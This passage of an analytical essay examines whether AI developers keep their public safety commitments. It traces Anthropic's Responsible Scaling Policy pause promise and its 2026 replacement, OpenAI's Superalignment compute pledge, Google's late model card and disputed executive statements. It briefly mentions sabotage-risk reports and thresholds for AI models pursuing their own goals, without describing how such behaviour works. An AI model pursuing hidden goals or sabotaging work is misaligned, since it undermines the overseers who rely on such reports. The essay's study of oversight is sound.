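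*Malleable Lies*, a later study of a high-stakes game show, found that contestants who made conditional or merely implied statements cooperated less often than those who made plain ones. Dishonest players may prefer wording that they can later claim was true. A promise to pause has to be conditional on a test, so a condition isn't suspicious in itself, but a vague one such as "unless the situation changes" deserves more suspicion.

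Whether the speaker volunteered the promise also matters. Van den Assem and colleagues cite research on a Dutch game show in which contestants who made a promise unprompted were more likely to cooperate, but those who promised at the host's request were not. Altman told a senator in 2023 that OpenAI would sometimes need to pause, but he was answering a question.

Promises may predict behaviour without changing it. In an experiment in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, players who wrote promises were more trustworthy even when nobody received the messages. Yet preventing players from making promises did not make them less trustworthy on average. Perhaps trustworthy people make more promises. If so, a promise can still help an outsider predict what a company will do, but campaigners who push a reluctant company into promising may gain little.

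Finally, people seem to care whether someone they let down will learn what they lost by trusting them. In *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, Sengupta and Vanberg (2022) told players, before they decided whether to keep a promise, how much their partner would have earned by not trusting them. Their evidence suggests that players wanted to spare their partners regret, which the partners would feel only if they learned that figure too. Legislators who hold off on regulation because a developer promised to pause will rarely learn what a law would have prevented, so this motive is probably weaker in AI policy.

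### Teams keep fewer promises

Companies usually decide in groups. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game at Ohio State University with individuals and with two-person teams whose members discussed every choice in a private chat. Individuals made clear promises to roll in about 57% of cases and teams in about 56%, but individuals kept 60% of those promises and teams kept 27%. Rolling was worth $10 to A on average, so trusting an individual's promise earned A about $6 and trusting a team's earned $2.70, compared with $5 for refusing.

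The chats show how this happened. One team member asked whether taking the money made them a bad person, and their teammate answered that it was "worth the guilt". Some teams had already decided not to roll when they wrote their promise.

Nielsen and colleagues then tested whether team members were selfish out of loyalty to each other. In new sessions, one member decided alone, without talking to the other, who received the same pay. These players rolled more than 60% of the time, compared with 45% for individuals and about 26% for teams that talked, so loyalty doesn't explain the broken promises. The researchers think teammates who could talk gave each other excuses, while a lone decision-maker worried about looking selfish to a partner who could guess the choice from the payment.

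This experiment is the most relevant of them to AI developers, and it casts doubt on the idea that a group keeps promises more reliably than one person. Taken literally, it supports OpenAI's reliance on its chief executive over Anthropic's reliance on its board. But two anonymous students with identical pay are a poor model of a board that keeps minutes and has members with different interests. The danger of a broken promise is greatest in a small group of managers who all own shares and want to launch the model.

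### The Business Roundtable's statement

The laboratory studies can't show what happens when a chief executive makes a public promise on behalf of a large company. A better test came in August 2019, when 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of leaders of major American companies. The Roundtable had long held that a company's main duty was to its shareholders, but the new statement committed the signatories to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders, meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

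In *'Stakeholder' Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, the Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) asked whether the companies had agreed to this. They argued that chief executives who wanted to change their companies' purpose would at least have consulted their boards. The State Financial Officers Foundation (2024), which opposes the statement, reported that of the 48 companies that disclosed whether their board had approved the signing, 47 said it had not. The Roundtable's president and the Society for Corporate Governance disputed the inference. A chief executive might reasonably see no need for a board vote on a statement that describes what the company already does, but in that case signing it committed the company to nothing new.

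Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, then checked more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed. Within two years, 105 of them had updated their corporate governance guidelines, which set out what the board should pursue. Only nine had changed the language on the company's purpose, and 57 had kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and still mentioned only shareholders' long-term interests. None of the companies tied directors' pay to the treatment of other stakeholders.

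Shareholders of 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement, and every company opposed them. Most of the companies said in filings or submissions to the SEC that signing did not require any changes. Outsiders could therefore compare what the chief executives had told the public with what their companies told a regulator.

The Roundtable's president defended the statement in 2020, writing that companies had kept their commitments. Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, also defend it, arguing that it was meant to inform investors about executives' values, not to create duties. Signatories who later acted against the statement risked public embarrassment, so executives who didn't share its values had more reason not to sign.

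Dammann and Lawrence found some support for this in the companies' behaviour. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2019 they already scored higher on their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and their scores for employees and communities improved further. Their share prices also rose when the statement came out, though Dammann and Lawrence warn that this result may be a statistical artefact. The high scores in 2019 suggest that companies which already behaved well were more likely to sign, and signing may not have caused the later improvement.

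Both sides may be right, because Bebchuk and Tallarita mainly tested whether the statement bound the companies, while Dammann and Lawrence tested whether it predicted their behaviour. It seems to have barely bound the companies and to have predicted their behaviour a little. Part of the reason is its vagueness. A memo in The Lipton Archive's *Business Roundtable Embraces Stakeholder Corporate Governance* (2019) explains that directors may use their own judgement to balance stakeholders' interests, and that courts will generally defer to them. A safety framework with a named test and a threshold leaves less room for judgement.

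An AI executive's interview is much closer to the Roundtable's statement. If Altman or Amodei announces a new safety principle, outsiders can repeat Bebchuk and Tallarita's check by seeing whether the company's framework has changed a year later. They can also read what the company says about the principle in documents for which it is legally liable. Bebchuk and Tallarita worry that empty pledges do harm by persuading people that regulation is unnecessary, which applies equally to promises about AI.

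### What ordinary employees reveal

Junior staff often know how a company behaves, even though they can't make commitments on its behalf. Campbell and Shang tested this in *Tone at the Bottom* (2022), using employee reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They used statistical methods to build a measure from language in the reviews that was associated with corporate misconduct. The measure predicted misconduct in data they had not used to build it, and it improved on forecasts based on the companies' star ratings, size, financial performance, industry, past violations and press coverage. It was also associated with more whistleblower complaints later.

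The improvement over star ratings suggests that outsiders should read what staff describe as well as count how many are happy. But the method would be hard to copy for AI safety. Campbell and Shang had many companies and a long record of violations to learn from, while there are only a few leading AI developers and hardly any official findings that one broke a safety rule. Also, many employees may notice a culture of cutting corners, but perhaps only a dozen know that a particular model failed a test.

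Employees also expose specific wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases brought to light by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed about 17%, auditors about 10% and the SEC about 7%. Most of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

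Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that money encourages reporting and that many employees elsewhere knew something and kept quiet, so silence from an AI developer's staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. But the study includes only frauds that someone had exposed. Fraud is also illegal and leaves financial records, whereas weakening a voluntary safeguard may be lawful, in which case an employee may have no official body to report it to.

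### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Responsible Care is an older example of an industry that promised to regulate itself. American chemical companies adopted the programme in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to endorse its principles on health, safety and the environment, but in the early years the association did not penalise members that ignored them.

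In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using data on toxic emissions from thousands of plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, partly because poor performers can join and benefit from the programme's reputation.

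AI developers are less able to use a shared label to hide poor safety practices, because there are few of them and each publishes its own safety framework. California and the European Union can also penalise some failures. But where no law covers a promise, the voluntary frameworks have the same weakness as early Responsible Care, so a developer's decision to publish one is poor evidence that it is safer than its rivals.

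Outsiders also have worse data on AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year in a standard form. AI developers largely choose their own tests, so nobody can yet compare them as directly.

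## Anthropic's pause commitment: what staff said, what the text said, what happened

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, included a promise to stop building more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind. This was much more specific than the broad principles Responsible Care asked its early members to endorse. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with a weaker one. Critics say people had relied on the original, partly because of what Anthropic's staff had told them about it. Every version of the policy is public, and many of the people involved have argued about it under their own names, so outsiders can compare the staff's assurances with the text and with what the company did.

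### The promise not to push the frontier

Before the argument about the RSP, some people believed Anthropic had promised not to "push the frontier" by building models more capable than everyone else's. They worried that a leading developer makes its rivals hurry, however careful it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly agrees. He writes that a company in the lead has more power to pull its rivals towards safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

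Ruben Bloom, who works on the online forum LessWrong, recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees justified working at the company by saying it "commits to not push the frontier". Mowshowitz, who collects this and many other statements from the dispute in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), had the same impression and says that people made major life decisions because of it. But he allows that Anthropic may never strictly have promised this and that the claim may have grown stronger as people repeated it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks Anthropic did make such a promise but concedes that the evidence is "largely private". Many of the employees he asked disagreed.

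The most useful testimony comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who wrote in 2026 that "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric" had mattered more than the RSP in recruiting people who worried about safety. This was awkward for his employer, so he had little reason to invent it. It supports Bloom's memory that staff talked this way. It doesn't show that the company promised anything, because Thomas didn't say who used the rhetoric or how firm it was. None of the people Mowshowitz quotes produced a document containing such a promise.

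By April 2026 Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's models "very clearly the frontier". Anyone who had relied on the assurance in 2022 had forecast wrongly and had no written commitment to cite. According to Bloom, the case for trusting Anthropic by then rested instead on the RSP, which was at least in writing.

### The text from 2023 to 2025

The first RSP grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build them before it could comply with the safety procedures for their level. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but Anthropic says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. The promise was therefore vaguest for later models, which were more likely to require a pause.

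Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023 it told readers to expect mostly incremental updates. It also described one situation in which another actor's behavior might lead it to loosen its restrictions. GovAI quotes the original wording, which described an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Outsiders almost certainly couldn't have enforced any of this as a contract.

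Anthropic made this exception much wider in version 2.0, from October 2024. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government for regulation. GovAI points out that this clause, a footnote, made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

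Most readers probably missed the wider exception. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes version 2.0 as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and the eleven notable changes it lists do not include the exception.

Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't develop in neat levels, so it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic previously had to defend against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees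 able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in the same month as that second change, so a critic can say that the company weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them. But Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, while it was still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. This is the best evidence that the policy affected what the company did. Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the RSP, says that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for biological and chemical weapons without something very like the RSP.

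Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but people inside the company were already discussing how to replace it. Thomas says many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for it that February. Anthropic could discuss replacing the commitment while still following it. For about a year, though, many employees knew more about whether the commitment was likely to last than a reader of the policy did.

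### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its general promise to pause if it couldn't meet stricter ones. It moved many of the stricter safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports, a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and three commitments that depend on its competitors.

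Two of the three commitments can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the rate of AI progress. One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Under the third, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay anything.

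The first commitment does not apply if Anthropic has a close competitor, and the second does not apply if a competitor is careless. So neither applies when Anthropic is racing a close and careless competitor, which is probably when outsiders would most want a promise. Karnofsky wrote that these commitments were meant to signal intentions and that both their benefits and their drawbacks were "pretty low". They may soon matter, since Anthropic told investors in November that it might imminently reach the threshold for a highly capable model.

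| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How competitors affect this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for a model's level | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Whenever it lacked the safeguards its policy required | Anthropic might lower the requirements if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
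| 3.0, February 2026 | Only when it had a clear lead, or when its competitors had strong safety measures and it had not matched them | The duty to delay depends on them from the start |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, though it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

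Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it relied on its general right to amend the policy, which required no trigger, and didn't claim that a competitor had triggered the exception in version 2.

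Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety policy about two weeks after reporting that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of the old thresholds. A model would cross that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to write an affirmative case, identifying the main risks of models pursuing their own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that the judgment was "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on sabotage risks anyway. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement to write an affirmative case, although Anthropic's risk reports may include some of the same material.

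The change needed the board's approval, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board gave it only "very recently" before the release. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so readers of the RSP could learn of the change as late as that day. Pacific Bell's managers, by contrast, had months to prepare for the end of their job-security policy.

In April, Anthropic stated explicitly in version 3.1 that it could still pause in situations the policy didn't cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, which is accurate because a company can always be more careful than its own voluntary policy requires. The wording in version 3.4 is more favorable to pausing, but "strongly consider" still allows the company to decide against it.

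### Public replies and private assurances

The best-known staff statement is Evan Hubinger's public reply to a critic who complained in 2023 that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, or for how long. Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He also pointed out that Anthropic had committed to working out, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt development beyond that level. Anthropic dropped essentially that commitment in March 2025.

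Hubinger argued in 2026 that people were misusing his reply. The policy did state its conditions for pausing, and he said he had been answering the claim that it didn't, not the separate claim that Anthropic might later change them. This is a fair reading of his words, and Thomas agrees that the quotation is a poor example. But the critic had asked when Anthropic *would actually pause*, and Habryka replied that the worry about later changes had come up in the same conversation. Habryka argued that the decisive condition turned out to be whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea, and that the policy couldn't settle this in advance. Hubinger described the text accurately, but his scornful tone probably discouraged readers from asking how long the policy would last.

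According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also forecast a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

Habryka's other evidence is his memory of private conversations. He says Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He also says employees told him at events that the company was aiming to protect its models from state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He doesn't name them. He already suspected Anthropic of breaking its word about the frontier, which may have biased his memory. But that suspicion also gave him a reason to ask direct questions, so he is less likely to be reporting a vague impression.

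Two people who defend the new policy partly back him up. Thomas wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3 reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast, and that the company was responsible for this. These admissions make the general pattern believable, though not any particular conversation. Karnofsky also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and can't remember hearing such assurances himself.

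Karnofsky's own public writing was more guarded. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of policies like the RSP. When METR introduced the idea, it suggested that companies leave themselves some flexibility in case others rushed ahead. A company that used this flexibility would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. In a later report on "if-then" commitments, Karnofsky proposed an escape clause in case a developer not following such commitments was close to building more capable models.

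Even Karnofsky sounded firmer elsewhere in the same report, where he wrote that developers would delay their models "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. A critic observed that it would be odd to read "if needed" as "unless others don't delay". Habryka nevertheless finds what Karnofsky told him clear and consistent, and exempts Karnofsky from the complaint.

Karnofsky is not neutral, because he has worked at Anthropic full time since January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he had written about escape clauses before he started that job, so he didn't invent the idea in 2026 to excuse the company.

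### Was it a broken promise?

The critics' case doesn't depend on the pause having been a good idea. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise, because otherwise nobody has a reason to be careful about making one. Mowshowitz agrees, and says he knows of almost nobody who wants Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would.

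They care that others relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He also thought it plausible that the promise had helped attract investors, but couldn't confirm this. He wrote that a commitment is useful because people can rely on it when circumstances turn unfavourable.

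Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruitment and declined to comment on fundraising. He disagreed about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into law. If the commitments turned out badly, he said, at least no government would have locked them in.

Critics also reject the defence that Anthropic had always called the policy a "living document". They say readers expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that gave the tests their purpose. Habryka suggests that an honest employee could have said in 2023 that the RSP was an internal policy published for transparency, which the company currently intended to follow and might change at any time.

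Among the defenders, Karnofsky says he wanted such policies to push companies into better safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal. Hubinger says he always made clear that the approach depended on turning the policies into regulation. He now considers that extremely unlikely, so he thinks people should expect less of the policies. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, admitted that the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026. He thought the new commitments still had some weight because outsiders could verify more of them.

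Karnofsky claimed that nobody had come close to requiring pauses. One commenter reasonably objected that the European code of practice, which Anthropic said it would sign, already requires developers to go ahead only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. However, this requirement is weaker than it sounds because developers largely decide for themselves what counts as acceptable.

Karnofsky also argues that keeping the promise would have done harm. Anthropic's leaders thought it fairly likely that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Readers generally understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without something like a years-long pause. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security for AI models was "currently not possible". The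 prospect of a pause also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was below a threshold. If the policy was distorting the company's judgement of risk, dropping the promise may have helped it report risk more honestly.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He denied that the company had made a U-turn. His denial is hard to accept, since Karnofsky himself says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from implied promises to pause.

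Both sides agree that it was better for Anthropic to say openly that it was changing the policy than to break it quietly. Mowshowitz thanks the company for telling people in advance. Announcing the change doesn't undo the fact that people relied on the promise, but it lets them stop relying on it before a dangerous model arrives. The episode also shows that a commitment can bind a company very little if the company has the right to amend it. Anthropic never had to break the rule because it could change it, which took about a year of internal work and brought some bad headlines. Karnofsky thinks even that was somewhat too much friction.

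Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, reacted badly to the change at first and then became more positive. They say a company that might not meet its own requirements could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and be tempted to understate its own contribution to the risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have warned the world more strongly than a report. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

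GovAI also worries that some of the eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's may now follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments, without adding anything like the risk reports. It thinks Anthropic's argument about collective action commits the company to campaigning harder for regulation than it had by then. Amodei has since moved in that direction, proposing legislation in November with compulsory testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

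Chris Painter of METR, which helped design this kind of policy, said Anthropic was shifting into "triage mode" because methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about "frog-boiling", where danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds, despite their faults, would have given outsiders a specific point at which to ask why Anthropic hadn't stopped.

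### A delay without a promise

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company postponed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

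This supports Karnofsky's claim that removing the commitment didn't mean Anthropic would go ahead whatever the risk. The 2023 promise covered pausing development "and/or" delaying deployment, and this was the milder of the two. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Six weeks probably isn't long enough, and the cost is unclear. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a short pause than that it would accept the long one Karnofsky thought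 the old policy would require.

Anthropic has also kept some of the softer promises that replaced the pause. It had said that by January 2027 it would build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October. Anthropic's second major commitment was to publish risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. Anthropic judges its own progress on the roadmap, but these goals are specific enough for outsiders to notice if it misses one.

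### What a careful reader could have inferred in 2023

Someone who read only the policy in late 2023 would have found a clear promise about the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, and very little about the levels above it. They would also have seen that the board could rewrite the whole policy. They could reasonably have predicted, correctly, that Anthropic would put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, because the requirements were specific and looked achievable.

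She would have had much less reason to expect a pause at a later level. Anthropic had not yet said what it would require there, and it would have years to change its mind. A pause would also cost far more then than in 2023, when the company had less revenue to lose. Someone who considered those incentives might have put the chance of a long pause quite low. But the text encouraged too much confidence. Anthropic had told readers to expect incremental changes and had reserved its one exception for an extreme emergency, so she could fairly have expected the basic rule to survive.

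For most people, the staff's assurances probably made this forecast worse. They added almost nothing to the published conditions for a pause, and they drew attention away from the board's power to change those conditions. Someone who heard "it binds us to the mast" from a dozen employees might have felt very sure of the commitment. But the employees worked for the same company and shared hopes for regulation, so their statements were closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. They may all have been sincere, but in 2023 they could know only what Anthropic intended, not what its leaders would want in 2026, when rivals were close and the US government had lost interest in safety rules.

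Karnofsky's writing would have improved the forecast, because he explained when a company might stop complying. But the exception he described depended on another developer's behaviour, and Anthropic dropped the promise before it said any developer had behaved that way. The most informative question to ask Anthropic's staff in 2023 would have been what it would take for the board to remove the pause commitment, and who outside the company could object before it did.

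## Other cases in which statements, documents and practice diverged

Anthropic's dropped pause commitment is the best documented dispute of its kind, but outsiders have been able to compare what people at AI companies said with a document or with what the company did in several others since 2023. In some, the company fell short of an official promise. In others, an executive's account didn't match the documents, an employee described a model too loosely, or a chief executive called for limits that his own company hadn't adopted.

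### Official promises that fell short

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the promised 20%. Leaders of research teams nearly always want more computing power, so Leike's complaint alone would prove little, but the anonymous sources made a more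 specific claim that is consistent with it.

Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. That summer he restated the pledge as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety work across the whole company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told US senators that OpenAI had never intended those resources for just one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, while "safety" could also include filtering ChatGPT's answers.

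Altman also changed the amount, perhaps unintentionally. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and later had 1,000, the original pledge would require 20 units, or 2% of the new total. His restatement, taken literally, would require 200. Outsiders couldn't check either version without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had and how the company used it. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time to keep the original promise, even though the team it announced alongside the promise no longer exists.

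In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant new models more capable than the existing frontier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it also promised to be publicly transparent about how it handles severe risks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card, the kind of report that some other labs call a system card. Within days, anyone could use the model for free.

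Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the model card when it made the model generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

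Google published the card about two months before general availability in June, the point Doshi had named. Neither of Google's earlier promises set a deadline. But the White House pledge covered public releases and made no exception for experimental ones, and a model that anyone can use for free is public in the ordinary sense. If a company can postpone a duty by calling a release experimental, it can decide for itself when the duty applies.

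### Executives whose accounts didn't match the documents

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision allowing the company to do so and said, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

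Piper then obtained the founding documents of the company that managed the employees' equity. Several passages gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity or stop people from selling it, and Altman had signed the documents in April 2023. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month before the story came out, and took the blame for not catching it sooner. OpenAI apologised, told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

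Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he knew about the threat to departing staff, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. The difference hardly matters in law, since a signature normally binds a company whether or not the signer read the text, but it matters more to an outsider deciding whether to believe Altman next time. His claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity is easier to test, because a former employee who had lost equity could have come forward. I know of no public evidence that anyone did.

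In July 2024 Habryka revealed that Anthropic had used similar terms. Its agreements were part of severance packages, and nobody has accused it of threatening equity that staff had already earned. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had recognised that using such terms routinely conflicted with its mission and had been removing them. He wrote that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and added, "we regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

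Habryka called this last part a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit" and said that Anthropic had since released him from it. Nanda had signed the agreement, so he is a better witness on this point than Habryka. McCandlish may have meant other, vaguer agreements, but his wording would have led readers to think that the problem was poor drafting.

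When the co-founder told people that they were free to speak, he was giving permission, and former employees could reasonably rely on it. He also called the old agreements unclear, which was wrong for at least one of them. An outsider could sensibly trust the permission while doubting his account of the agreements.

Altman's account of a military contract led to a similar dispute in 2026. That February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused a term allowing the government to use its models for any lawful purpose, which it feared would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic over the label in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld it in September.

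On the day of Trump's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network. He named a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force as two of the company's most important principles. He wrote that "we put them into our agreement". Many readers understood him to mean that OpenAI had obtained the limits that Anthropic had been punished for demanding.

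The next day, OpenAI published extracts from the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The ban on using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons applied only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The surveillance clause likewise referred to existing legal authorities. The principles appeared in the contract, but largely as a restatement of rules the Pentagon already had to follow. Altman did not indicate this in his summary.

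OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood, so the government couldn't loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies later. It also said it would keep control of its own technical safeguards, have security-cleared staff involved, and be able to end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Within days Altman announced new wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. He admitted the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

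The amendment suggests that the critics had found a real gap, since otherwise OpenAI would have had little to add. It also shows that publishing even part of a contract is useful, because without the extracts outsiders would have had only Altman's summary, and OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to improve the terms.

### A researcher's post about Claude

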